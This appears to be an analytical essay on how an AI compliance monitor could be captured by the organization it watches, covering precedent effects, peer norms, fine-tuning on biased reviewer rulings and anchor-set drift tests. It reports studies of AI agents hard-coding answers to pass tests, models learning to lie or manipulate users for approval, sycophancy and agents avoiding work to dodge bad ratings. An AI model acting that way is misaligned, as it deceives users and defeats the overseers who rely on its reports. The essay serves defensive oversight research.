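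The human effect also depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with 51 people online. When blue dots became rare and people received no feedback, they called more dots blue, as before. When the computer told them after every answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. They could tell the colors apart equally well either way, and only their threshold for calling a dot blue moved. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep answering "no" and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of volunteers judging pictures of skin lesions, people with feedback likewise became more reluctant to report a target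 when targets were rare. Without feedback, the opposite shift was weak at best.

An embedded monitor seldom learns whether a verdict was right, but it does hear from the plant's staff, who complain about findings against the plant and never about orders wrongly cleared. Rare violations might make the monitor stricter if it had no feedback, but it could treat these complaints as feedback showing that all its mistakes are false alarms. It is only a guess that one-sided complaints would have an effect similar to or stronger than that of the feedback in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, which was accurate and covered both kinds of mistake.

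It is also far from clear that machines share the human tendency. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) trained a small neural network on labeled examples in which one category became rare, then tested it without feedback. The network leaned toward the common category, the opposite of what people do without feedback, and recognized only 61% of the rare items. Albrecht and Spektor note that systems trained to minimize errors generally favor whatever is common. Their network was tiny compared with a language model, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that the human effect carries over.

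### How past cases shift a model's standard

An experiment with current language models comes closer to a monitor's work. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide refund requests and similar claims under written policies. In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play, but the policy guaranteed refunds only below two hours and left other requests to discretion. The main test used 65 requests that were close calls for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Before each decision, the researchers gave the model three similar past cases, and they varied the facts of those cases separately from their recorded decisions.

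When the past cases were shown without decisions, their facts had a contrast effect, as in the human studies. DeepSeek approved a request 26 percentage points less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was 21 points. Perhaps a request from a customer who played for three hours looks worse next to requests from three customers who played for less than two. The effect was about as large for requests that human annotators thought the model should approve, so it did not simply correct the model's mistakes.

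Recorded decisions had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Changing all three from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 42 points for DeepSeek and 33 for Luna. For a monitor, the combined effect of cases and decisions matters most. DeepSeek approved 55% of requests when it saw no past cases, 44% when it saw good cases correctly recorded as approved, and 74% when it saw bad cases wrongly recorded as approved. A monitor that had cleared only proper orders might therefore become a little stricter, while one whose precedents included improper orders it had cleared would become more lenient, much as engineers did when they compared new seal damage with damage they had already accepted.

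This result warrants some caution. The past cases were near-copies of the request. When Yao and colleagues used cases resembling a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9 points, although the effect of the facts remained at 22. They also had the model decide three clear-cut cases earlier in the same conversation, which is more like a stream of work. Approval was 9 points lower after approvable cases than after deniable ones, but the margin of error included no effect. The model's own decisions on those cases may have partly offset the contrast between their facts.

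Some norms are probably much harder to shift than others. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most AI safety judges kept their verdicts on a large majority of samples when given more context. They changed their verdicts more often on samples with unusual vocabulary, presumably because they had less prior knowledge about them. A monitor's idea of bribery might therefore stay the same through years at a plant, while its idea of what proves that an inquiry about pump seals took place could shift easily, because its training included little that is relevant.

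### What other agents call normal

A monitor also reads what the plant's agents write about their own conduct. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether one such remark can spread an idea of what is normal. The study put 1,260 agents, built on seven models, into teams and gave each agent a coding task it could not solve honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In some teams, a scripted teammate then said that it had written the expected answer straight into its code, and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites."

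The remark raised the share of agents that cheated only slightly, from 62.9% to 66.2%, but it had a larger effect on how they justified cheating. Among the cheaters, 13.7% described what they had done as normal practice, compared with 3.4% when the teammate stayed silent. Many treated the remark as a rule of their own group. One agent told its user that it was following "the team's established practice," though its only evidence was a single message from a stranger. The exact rates are uncertain because the AI judges and human coders who classified these statements agreed only moderately beyond chance.

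Results varied widely between models. Cheating by DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 78% to 98%, while the two Claude models never cheated and mentioned the teammate's conduct in about nine in ten final reports. An honest teammate, which said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, reduced cheating across all models to 55.7%. This was a bigger change than the dishonest teammate produced, so an agency might do some good by showing the plant's agents examples of properly refused orders.

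The agents in this experiment were under pressure to finish a task, while a monitor has no test to pass, so the experiment is better evidence about the plant's purchasing agents than about its monitor. Those agents could pick up a bad practice from one another, causing the kind of slow worsening that a monitor misses when its idea of normal shifts too. The monitor would then find the phrase "established practice" in many files and could mistake this for independent confirmation, even if every agent got it from the same source.

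Agents can also settle on a shared practice without anyone proposing it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly selected copies each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if not. Each had a record of only its last five turns, and none was told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

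Some letters became the convention more often than others, even in models that showed no preference among them on the first turn. The preference arose as the copies interacted, so testing one copy alone would not have revealed it. The researchers then added agents that always played a different letter. Enough of these agents could overturn the convention, but the share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

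Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized the game from their training data and played it as the literature describes. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues respond that models asked about the game answered that they had a single partner, and that a few stubborn agents could not have overturned the result if the models had been following a memorized script. This is a good answer, but agreement may be less reliable than the original results suggest. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), only a minority of groups reached a single convention within about 200 rounds, though most were down to three or fewer.

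Judging compliance is very different from agreeing on letters. No letter is wrong, and the players earned points for agreeing, whereas a monitor's verdict can be wrong and nobody should reward it for matching the plant. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) also cautions that a shared pattern of behavior is not necessarily a social norm, which depends on what the members of a group expect of one another. The most plausible risk is that a monitor picks up the plant's definitions of words. Suppose the regulation leaves "emergency" undefined, and the purchasing agents gradually start using it for any order due within a week. A monitor that sorts orders with the agents' vocabulary would adopt their definition without deciding to. The agency could prevent this by writing its own definition and having the monitor apply it to the dates in the file.

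### Who may change the norm

One objection to keeping any reference fixed is that rules go out of date, and a monitor that held a plant to last decade's practice would be a nuisance and sometimes unjust. For example, vendors may have stopped issuing written stock notices, so that a phone call is now the best proof available. Bate and Lloyd (2026), in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, argue that organizations should not try to freeze their values, which always change with daily practice. They recommend periodically reviewing important decisions to see how the meaning of words like "fairness" has changed, and making clear who owns the reasoning behind those decisions.

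The objection is right that norms should change. But as with the August exceptions, a count of past orders can change only the monitor's description of what the plant does, not the standard for what it may do. If 50% of exceptions now lack proof, the monitor should record that figure and keep applying the same standard until someone with the authority to change it does so.

As with disputed readings of a rule, the outside principal or whoever made the rule should decide whether to change it. The plant can ask for a change and submit evidence, and the monitor can report that a rule no longer seems to fit. But if the agency takes a year to answer, honest buyers will accumulate violations all year for following a sensible new practice. An exception with an end date would be fairer to them, and it would lapse unless the agency renewed it.

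Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose a technical form for such decisions. The system stores each safety rule as a digitally signed record with a version number, a scope and an expiry date, and software checks every critical action against the current version instead of relying on what an agent remembers. In a monitor, this would prevent anyone at the plant from quietly loosening the text of a rule. It would do less for words that require judgment, such as "in time," because the monitor can interpret them more leniently while the signed text stays the same. For those words, the agency also needs fixed cases with settled answers (an anchor set).

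The agency's idea of normal may also shift, since it learns about the plant largely from the monitor's reports. If unsupported stock statements gradually disappear from those reports, officials may conclude that the practice has stopped and see no harm in relaxing the rule. It would help to keep every earlier version of the standard, with the date and reasons for each change, so a court or legislature can compare the current version with the original. The agency should also look at some randomly drawn files itself before it approves a change.

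## Continued fine-tuning: how the organization's feedback enters the monitor's weights

Continued fine-tuning changes a monitor's weights, whereas persuasion, memory and selected evidence can shift its verdicts while the weights stay fixed. A monitor at a plant produces what looks like ideal training data, because each time it flags an order, someone who knows the plant decides whether the flag was right. If the monitor's supplier trains it on those decisions, the training builds the plant's judgment into its weights.

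### From a ruling to a label

Suppose the monitor's flags go first to a reviewer in the plant's compliance office, who removes false alarms before they take up the agency's time. Every quarter, the supplier fine-tunes the monitor using the reviewer's rulings as labels, the answers that training treats as correct. This adjusts the weights so that the monitor becomes more likely to give the same ruling on the same file.

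Suppose the monitor flags 40 emergency orders in a quarter, each justified only by the buyer's word that certified vendors had no stock, and 24 of them (60%) are real violations. The reviewer correctly dismisses the 16 legitimate orders but also dismisses 12 of the 24 violations, perhaps because the buyers are colleagues and their accounts sound plausible. As a result, only 12 of the 40 orders (30%) are labeled as violations.

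If the monitor flags only orders that it estimates have more than a 40% chance of being violations, training moves its estimate for this type from well above the threshold to below it. The monitor then stops flagging such orders, so the reviewer no longer provides labels for them. Even if the plant hired a scrupulous reviewer the next month, the error would persist, because the new reviewer would never see an order of this type.

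How much bias this takes depends on the type of case. If the true rate of violations is *p* and the reviewer wrongly dismisses a share *m* of them, the recorded rate is *p*(1 − *m*). It falls below a threshold *t* when

*m* > 1 − *t*/*p*

Types with a true rate just above the threshold are the easiest to silence. With a threshold of 40%, the reviewer has to dismiss more than 56% of the real violations to silence a type with a true rate of 90%, more than 33% for a rate of 60%, and more than 11% for a rate of 45%.

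Mistakes in the other direction are easier to correct. If a harsh reviewer upheld flags against honest orders, the monitor would keep flagging such orders, and a fairer reviewer's rulings would later bring the flag rate down. Even reviewers who erred equally often in both directions could leave the monitor too lenient, since only the lenient errors stop it from raising the flags that reviewers label. A real model doesn't keep a separate tally for each type of case, so the effect could be slower than in this example, or spread to similar cases.

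One commercial product already trains a model to follow a threshold like this. Cursor Tab suggests code edits to programmers, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *q*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

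0.75*q* − 0.25(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever *q* is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. If that 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, which is a clear improvement for a coding tool. Programmers are good judges of whether they want a suggestion. But a monitor with a similar reward would earn nothing for flagging a violation that the plant was sure to dismiss, and lose nothing by ignoring it.

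### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It arises when the data for judging a decision system come from that same system, as D'Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025). A bank, for example, can't find out whether applicants will repay unless it lends to them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, verification bias, where doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients and so misjudge how accurate their other tests are.

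More data of the same kind may not help. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) consider a bank whose first lending rule wrongly rejects a group of applicants who would repay often enough to be profitable. Nobody in the group gets a loan, so the bank never sees that they would repay. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a new rule can continue to exclude the group and still look optimal on the bank's data, even though a better rule exists. They propose making some decisions at random, so that every kind of applicant has a chance of a loan. Similarly, a monitor could flag a few randomly chosen orders that it would normally clear.

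Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here. If the monitor never flags a type of order, there are no labeled examples to give more weight to. They suggest using experts' judgments for the missing labels where the experts are consistent. At the plant, this could train the monitor on a bias the reviewers share, because a shared bias also makes their judgments consistent.

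*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) models software that sends police to particular neighborhoods and then learns from the crimes they discover there. The software can keep sending officers back to the same places regardless of the true crime rates. Crimes reported by residents weaken this loop but do not remove it. Information from outside the organization, such as tips from vendors, might similarly weaken the organization's influence on a monitor without removing it.

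The plant's labels are incomplete, like the bank's, but some are also wrong. The bank does not have this second problem, because a borrower's repayment or default is a reliable label for each loan it grants. Flagging orders at random would supply the missing labels without correcting the wrong ones. If the same reviewer ruled on the randomly flagged orders and still dismissed half of the violations, the recorded rate would stay at 30%.

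### Telling bias from honest correction

If the agency forbade training on the plant's rulings, the monitor would never learn from its false alarms. A neighboring plant might have an accurate reviewer and fewer violations.

| | Pump-seal plant, biased reviewer | Neighboring plant, accurate reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Orders flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Real violations among them | 24 | 12 |
| Flags the reviewer upholds | 12 | 12 |
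| Flags the reviewer dismisses | 28 | 28 |
| Real violations among the dismissals | 12 | 0 |
| Rate the monitor learns | 30% | 30% |

The monitor should stop flagging these orders at the neighboring plant, where the true rate is below its threshold, but keep flagging them at the pump-seal plant. The tallies of rulings are the same at both plants. The files may contain clues to the difference, but training rewards the model for matching the reviewer, whether or not the reviewer is right.

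To distinguish the two plants, the agency needs ground truth from outside them, such as vendors' records of what they had in stock on the day of each order. If it checked five randomly chosen dismissals at each plant, it would have a 96% chance of finding at least one real violation at the pump-seal plant and would find none at the neighboring plant. It would also need to check some orders that the monitor had not flagged, because once the monitor stops flagging orders, there are no new dismissals to check.

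Some questions can't be answered from outside records, such as whether a shortage was serious enough to count as an emergency. For those, the agency would have to rule on a sample of cases itself and use the rulings as labels.

### Models trained on approval

A monitor trained only to predict the reviewer's rulings will copy the reviewer's mistakes. If training instead rewards the monitor for winning approval, it may also learn to influence the reviewer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by repeatedly fine-tuning a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

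In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it badly when it mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. In two other settings, it learned harmful behavior even though the filter had left only borderline conversations to train on. Similarly, if an agency removed the plant's most obviously wrong dismissals from the training data, the debatable ones might still be enough to make the monitor lenient.

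In another setting, users asked for advice about harmful habits, and as few as 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. The model learned to recognize those users and encourage their habits, while still advising everyone else properly. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), it scored about the same as before training. A monitor might similarly pass the agency's tests on neutral files and be lenient only with the staff whose approval it was trained on.

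That is an inference from simulated users and fairly small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The experiment also provides little evidence about a monitor that learns only to predict rulings, since that training doesn't reward it for changing the reviewer's mind.

The models' written reasoning also changed, and in it they almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. They caution that such text may not reflect what produced the answer. A retrained monitor could therefore give sincere-sounding reasons for clearing an order, and the agency could not rely on those reasons to detect the change.

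### The GPT-4o update

Training on approval has also gone wrong with real users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Because these changes were made together, the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

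Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor check on a model trained partly to please users, because it measured the same kind of approval. An agency would repeat this mistake if it asked the plant whether its retrained monitor was working well.

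### Agents that keep learning at work

OpenAI released its update to everyone at once, but some systems now learn from users almost continuously. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor collects users' responses to its coding model, Composer, converts them into rewards, and deploys new weights as often as every five hours. In one test, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and kept slightly more of the model's edits.

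Composer also found ways to avoid bad ratings without improving. It was not penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It edited code much less often until the developers noticed and changed the reward. A monitor penalized for every dismissed flag might learn to request one more document instead of flagging the order. Cursor's developers could spot the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code. A drop in the monitor's flags would be harder to interpret, like the falling violation counts at device plants.

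Models can also become less cautious when nobody gives them biased feedback. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. All of them became less safe. In the two models they measured every ten steps, safety declined gradually and cumulatively over 200 steps of training. In a separate test, a computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions before self-training carried them out afterwards.

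No organization's interests guided this training, so the finding suggests that if the agency's monitor becomes more lenient after an update, fine-tuning itself could be the cause. To test whether the plant's rulings were responsible, the supplier could fine-tune a second copy on the same files with the agency's labels. If both copies became equally lenient, the cause would probably be the training itself.

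### What fine-tuning does to stated reasons

Fine-tuning can change how a model justifies its decisions as well as what it decides. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 9 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers took a collection of everyday rules about fairness and cheating and had another AI model write a norm-breaking version of each. They trained one copy of each model on the original rules and another on the norm-breaking ones, then gave both copies dilemmas about whether to reveal or conceal wrongdoing.

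In one dilemma, an auditor had to either disclose that executives had intervened in a decision or state that the investigation had found no issues. The original LLaMA model chose disclosure, citing an auditor's duty of transparency. The copy trained on norm-breaking rules chose to state that there were no issues, to protect the company's reputation.

Without special instructions, 85% of this copy's sampled reasons were self-interested, while the original LLaMA's were mostly safety rules or moral principles. For Pixtral, the figure was about 65%, though many of its answers were incoherent. The same training changed Qwen less, and about 70% of its reasons were still moral. The LLaMA sample's 180 responses were spread evenly over nine conditions, so the 85% is about 17 of 20 responses.

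The retrained LLaMA's answers were also mostly consistent with the rules it stated. It sometimes used the language of safety, such as setting clear boundaries, to justify concealment. Nguyen and colleagues point out that coherent reasons for a harmful choice are harder to contest than confused ones. A monitor's reports could therefore remain just as convincing as they become less accurate.

System prompts had effects as large as the training did. When the prompt demanded honesty and fairness, even the copy trained on norm-breaking rules gave only moral reasons in the sample. A norm-breaking prompt made 85% of the original LLaMA's reasons self-interested without any further training. An agency that controls its monitor's instructions may therefore be able to suppress some of what the monitor has learned from the plant's feedback. But the instructions wouldn't change the weights, so the learned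 behavior could return if someone later weakened them, and a test run under a strong honesty prompt could miss it.

The experiment is very different from a reviewer dismissing too many flags. Nguyen and colleagues trained on thousands of deliberately inverted rules, all written by one model, and the norm-breaking texts were also longer and had a larger vocabulary. The study shows that fine-tuning can install different norms in small models, but not whether ordinary rulings at a plant would do the same, or how many it would take.

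### How often deployed systems learn from local feedback

Most companies that deploy agents seem not to retrain the weights. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead. Developers preferred prompting because it needs less data and holds up better when a new model replaces the old one. The study ran from April to November 2025 and drew partly on its researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating its figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. LangChain's industry survey, *State of Agent Engineering*, also reports that fine-tuning agents is not widespread.

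Anti-money-laundering software is the clearest exception among monitoring systems. Google Cloud sells banks AML AI, which scores their customers for risk. Google Cloud's *Understand the AML data model and requirements* explains that records of a bank's own investigations help create the training labels. According to the company's *Lifecycle of a risk case*, a finished case is positive if it led the bank to end its relationship with the customer, and negative if it did not. The company's *Generate a model* advises banks to consider retraining every month. The product is still in active use, and the *AML AI release notes* list new versions from October 2026.

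A bank may have reasons to keep a profitable customer, so its decisions are imperfect evidence of who laundered money. The product also lets banks record "exploratory" alerts, which they raise for reasons other than risk, such as gathering data to improve the model. These could supply labels for kinds of customer the model would otherwise ignore. But the bank still investigates those alerts itself, so they would not correct a bias in its investigations. Unlike an embedded monitor, the system watches the bank's customers rather than the bank itself.

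Other systems have only part of the loop. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2026) describes a company that used human feedback from production to fine-tune components of its AI agent. These components routed and rephrased questions, and did not judge anyone's conduct. Microsoft offers an agent that sorts security alerts and can use analysts' feedback. According to Microsoft, an analyst who disagrees with a verdict can reclassify the case and leave a note in ordinary language, which the agent uses in later decisions. A system can do this by storing the notes, without changing its weights.

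None of these sources describes a monitor that reports to an outside principal but is trained on rulings by the organization it watches. The parts of such a system do exist, however. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations. For now, an organization's feedback is more likely to reach a monitor through its memory and instructions than through its weights.

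### Why a change in weights is hard to undo

If the monitor's notes contain the sentence "accept exceptions on this basis," the agency can find it, see when the monitor wrote it, and delete it. Fine-tuning instead spreads the influence of each ruling over many parameters, which also hold everything else the model has learned, so nobody can simply remove what it learned from one biased reviewer.

Resetting the monitor's memory does not change its weights. A fresh instance has the same weights as the long-running one, so agreement between them would not rule out a change caused by fine-tuning. If the supplier uses the same weights at other sites, the pump-seal plant's reviewer will influence verdicts there too, and replacing the plant's monitor with one from those sites would not remove that influence.

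The supplier can go back to earlier weights if it has kept them, but it then loses whatever the monitor has legitimately learned since. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o and took about 24 hours to restore it, after limiting the damage by changing the system prompt. It had noticed the problem within days because so many people were using the model. An agency that relied on its monitor's reports might not notice for months, by which time the supplier could have trained several newer versions from the faulty one.

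Some fine-tuning methods are easier to reverse. Nguyen and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. A supplier could keep a separate adapter for each plant and remove it when needed, which would also stop one plant's rulings from affecting the monitors at other plants. But each adapter would then learn only from its own plant. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to get worse when a model has a separate adapter for each user.

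Removing an adapter or restoring old weights leaves the biased labels in the supplier's database. If the supplier trains on them again, it will probably get a similarly biased monitor. To exclude the biased labels, the supplier would need to know who made each ruling and which rulings went into which version.

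## Measuring whether the monitor has changed

The agency will restore an earlier version of its monitor only if it notices that something is wrong, and the monitor's reports may not show it. Suppose the monitor reported 40 emergency orders as violations in its first quarter at the pump-seal plant and 15 in the same quarter a year later. The agency couldn't tell from those counts whether the buyers had started phoning certified vendors and logging the calls, or the monitor had started taking their word that they had called.

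### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss compare hasty claims of capture to convicting a son of murder because neighbors heard him argue with his father a few days before the death. Both the argument and an industry's motive to influence its regulator justify investigation, but neither is proof. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, Carpenter adds that generations of studies have shown decisions matching an industry's wishes, but few have shown that capture was the reason.

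Each of the three parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof has a counterpart for an AI monitor.

| What Carpenter and Moss require | What the agency needs to show about its monitor |
|---|---|
| An account of the public interest that evidence could refute | What the correct verdicts are in a set of test cases |
| A shift away from the public interest and toward the industry | The monitor's verdicts have moved away from the correct ones, in the plant's favor |
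| Action and intent by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift | Dealings with the plant caused the shift, whether or not anyone intended it |

The first part is easier for the agency than for a student of regulation, because the agency can rule on each test case itself. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that the public interest is hard to define and suggests using the intent of statutes as a benchmark.

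The third part has not been proven even in the best historical cases. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their standard, but say that proof of the airlines' role in the shift is still hard to find. The agency can get better evidence by comparing copies of its monitor.

Carpenter also worries about who could measure capture without bias, since courts are poorly suited to it, inspectors general are busy, and universities depend partly on corporate money. The people who settle the agency's test cases should likewise not work for the plant or the monitor's supplier.

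### Betting that the monitor has changed

An anchor set is a group of fixed cases, with settled correct answers, that the monitor judges again at intervals. These cases stay the same whether the plant improves or deteriorates, so a lasting change in the verdicts on them has to come from the monitor. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used this idea to find out whether a falling score meant that an AI product had become worse or that the AI judge scoring it had changed.

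For each anchor, Li's method calculates a gap between the judge and the human label:

*g* = (*y* − *h* + 1)/2

Li's judges scored the quality of text. For a compliance monitor, *y* could be its score for a file, from 0 for a clear violation to 1 for clear compliance, and *h* the score that humans settled on. A gap of 0.50 means the two agree. A higher gap means the monitor was more lenient than the humans, and a lower gap means it was harsher. The baseline *g*₀ is the monitor's average gap over the whole set before it starts work. It has to stay fixed, because a moving baseline would hide a slow change.

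The method then works like a series of bets. A tester starts with an imaginary $1, draws anchors at random, and bets on each that the monitor has become more lenient. Each result multiplies the money by

1 + *λ*(*g* − *g*₀)

where *λ* is the size of the bet. The tester has to choose *λ* before seeing the monitor's score. With a baseline of 0.50, the bet can be at most 2, which keeps the money from falling below zero. The tester also puts a separate $1 on the monitor having become harsher, with the sign in the formula reversed. An alarm sounds when either sum reaches

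2*R*/*α*

where *R* is the number of qualities the judge scores and *α* is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. With one quality and a 5% chance, the threshold is $40.

Suppose the baseline is 0.50 and the monitor becomes slightly more lenient, so every gap is now 0.55. With a bet of 2, each anchor multiplies the tester's money by 1 + 2 × 0.05, or 1.10. This comes to $2.59 after ten anchors, $17.45 after thirty, and $41.14 after 39, when the alarm sounds.

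If the monitor has not changed, its gaps still average *g*₀, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bets are fair. In a fair game that starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most one in 40. If it were higher, a player who always stopped at $40 would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The two directions together give a false-alarm chance of at most two in 40, or 5%. This limit follows from Ville's inequality and holds however long the agency keeps testing and however often it checks the totals.

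Real scores vary, so an alarm usually takes more than 39 anchors. If the monitor gives only a verdict of "complies" or "violation," each gap is 0, 0.50 or 1. Suppose it made no mistakes on the anchors at first but now wrongly clears 10% of them. The average gap is again 0.55, but the money doubles on one anchor in ten and stays the same on the rest. The money needs six doublings to pass $40, which takes 60 anchors on average.

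The test slows further if the monitor also reports some anchors wrongly. Suppose it originally cleared 5% of the anchors wrongly and reported another 5% wrongly, and now wrongly clears 15% while still wrongly reporting 5%. The average gap still rises from 0.50 to 0.55. But with a bet of 2, a single wrongly reported anchor would wipe out all the money, so the tester has to bet less. The best bet is 1, and the alarm then takes roughly 140 anchors. In practice nobody knows the best bet in advance, so Li's method estimates it from earlier gaps.

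### What the anchors detected

Li simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with a change after the first 300. For every five answers, the tester drew one anchor from a pool of 200. In one test, a newer Gemini model silently replaced the judge and gave scores up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors detected this in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers (about 100 anchors) after the change. On a second dataset, made up of text summaries, they detected it in 50 of 60 runs.

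The test's detection rate depended heavily on the number of anchors. With only 50 anchors, and one drawn for every twenty answers, the test detected the version change in 4 of 60 runs on either dataset.

In another test, the same judge received a prompt telling it to score more strictly. This made the product look worse and could set off the product alarm. Li's rule attributed the alarm to the judge if the anchors' alarm went off first or no more than 300 answers later. Half of the 120 runs also included a real decline in the product. The rule correctly identified the judge as a cause in 110 runs and attributed the alarm to the product in the other ten.

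Li also tried what the paper describes as the usual industry practice, a rolling test that checks recent gaps for a significant difference after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. With a 5% error rate, twenty independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A more careful classical method, calibrated on unchanged streams, raised few false alarms but detected the more lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

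The lenient judge is the closer parallel to capture. Li's product alarm responded only to falling scores, so a judge that became more generous could never set it off. Similarly, a lenient monitor would report fewer violations to the agency, and nothing in its reports would prompt an investigation. The agency therefore has to test anchors on a schedule rather than wait until something looks wrong.

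### Anchors for a monitor with a memory

Li tested the method on version and prompt changes, not on capture. Those changes took effect immediately and in every case, whereas capture could be gradual and affect only some kinds of order. Li acknowledges that the method is weaker when a judge changes on only one topic.

Slow changes are also harder to detect because ordinary variation tends to make the bets lose money while nothing is wrong. If the monitor changes in its second year, only a few cents of the original $1 may be left to bet. The agency could restart with $1 every quarter, but each restart carries its own chance of a false alarm, up to 5% under the threshold above.

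The monitor also has to judge the anchors with its memory loaded. Sending them to a copy with an empty memory tests the weights and instructions but not the notes that may have changed the verdicts. The anchors must not enter that memory, though, or the monitor could look up its earlier verdict and repeat it. To prevent this, the agency can copy the monitor together with its memory, have the copy judge one anchor, and then delete the copy. Using a new conversation for each anchor also avoids the self-attribution bias that models show toward their own recent work. Testing copies does not interrupt the monitor's work, so the agency could run all 200 anchors every month, even at a plant that places only a few emergency orders.

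The anchors should resemble the cases most at risk. Real orders from the plant have the right vocabulary and paperwork, but the monitor may already have notes on them. The agency could change the names, dates and parts, then check that the correct verdict is still the same. Some anchors should also include the kind of explanation the plant offers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that a list of defects belonging to another research proposal lowered an older Qwen version's scores for sound proposals about three times as much as a newer version's. Anchors without such material would not have revealed this difference.

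Artificial test cases can also overstate or understate how much a monitor has changed. When Zhang and Yang compared two versions of Gemma, the newer one was harsher by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, where the margin of error included no change. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors but 0.73 on the wider set. The agency should add new kinds of anchor as the plant's business changes, as Kleinkop and colleagues' work on changing streams of cases also suggests. It should keep the old ones too, with a separate baseline for each group.

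An alarm shows that the monitor has changed, but the change may be an improvement. For example, the monitor may have learned the plant's codes and stopped reporting honest orders as violations. Comparing its new verdicts with the labels shows whether it has become more or less accurate.

### When the average hides the change

Li's test tracks the average gap, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change a lot. The newer of Zhang and Yang's two Gemma versions was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third of ordinary proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A monitor could similarly become stricter about missing certificates and more lenient about emergencies. If the two shifts were equally large and the anchors were evenly divided between the two kinds of case, the average would not change.

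Running a separate test for each kind of case solves this, though the alarm comes slightly later. With two kinds, the threshold doubles to $80 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. If every gap on the emergency anchors rose from 0.50 to 0.55, the alarm would go off after 46 of those anchors instead of 39. The agency would still have to guess in advance which kinds of case to separate.

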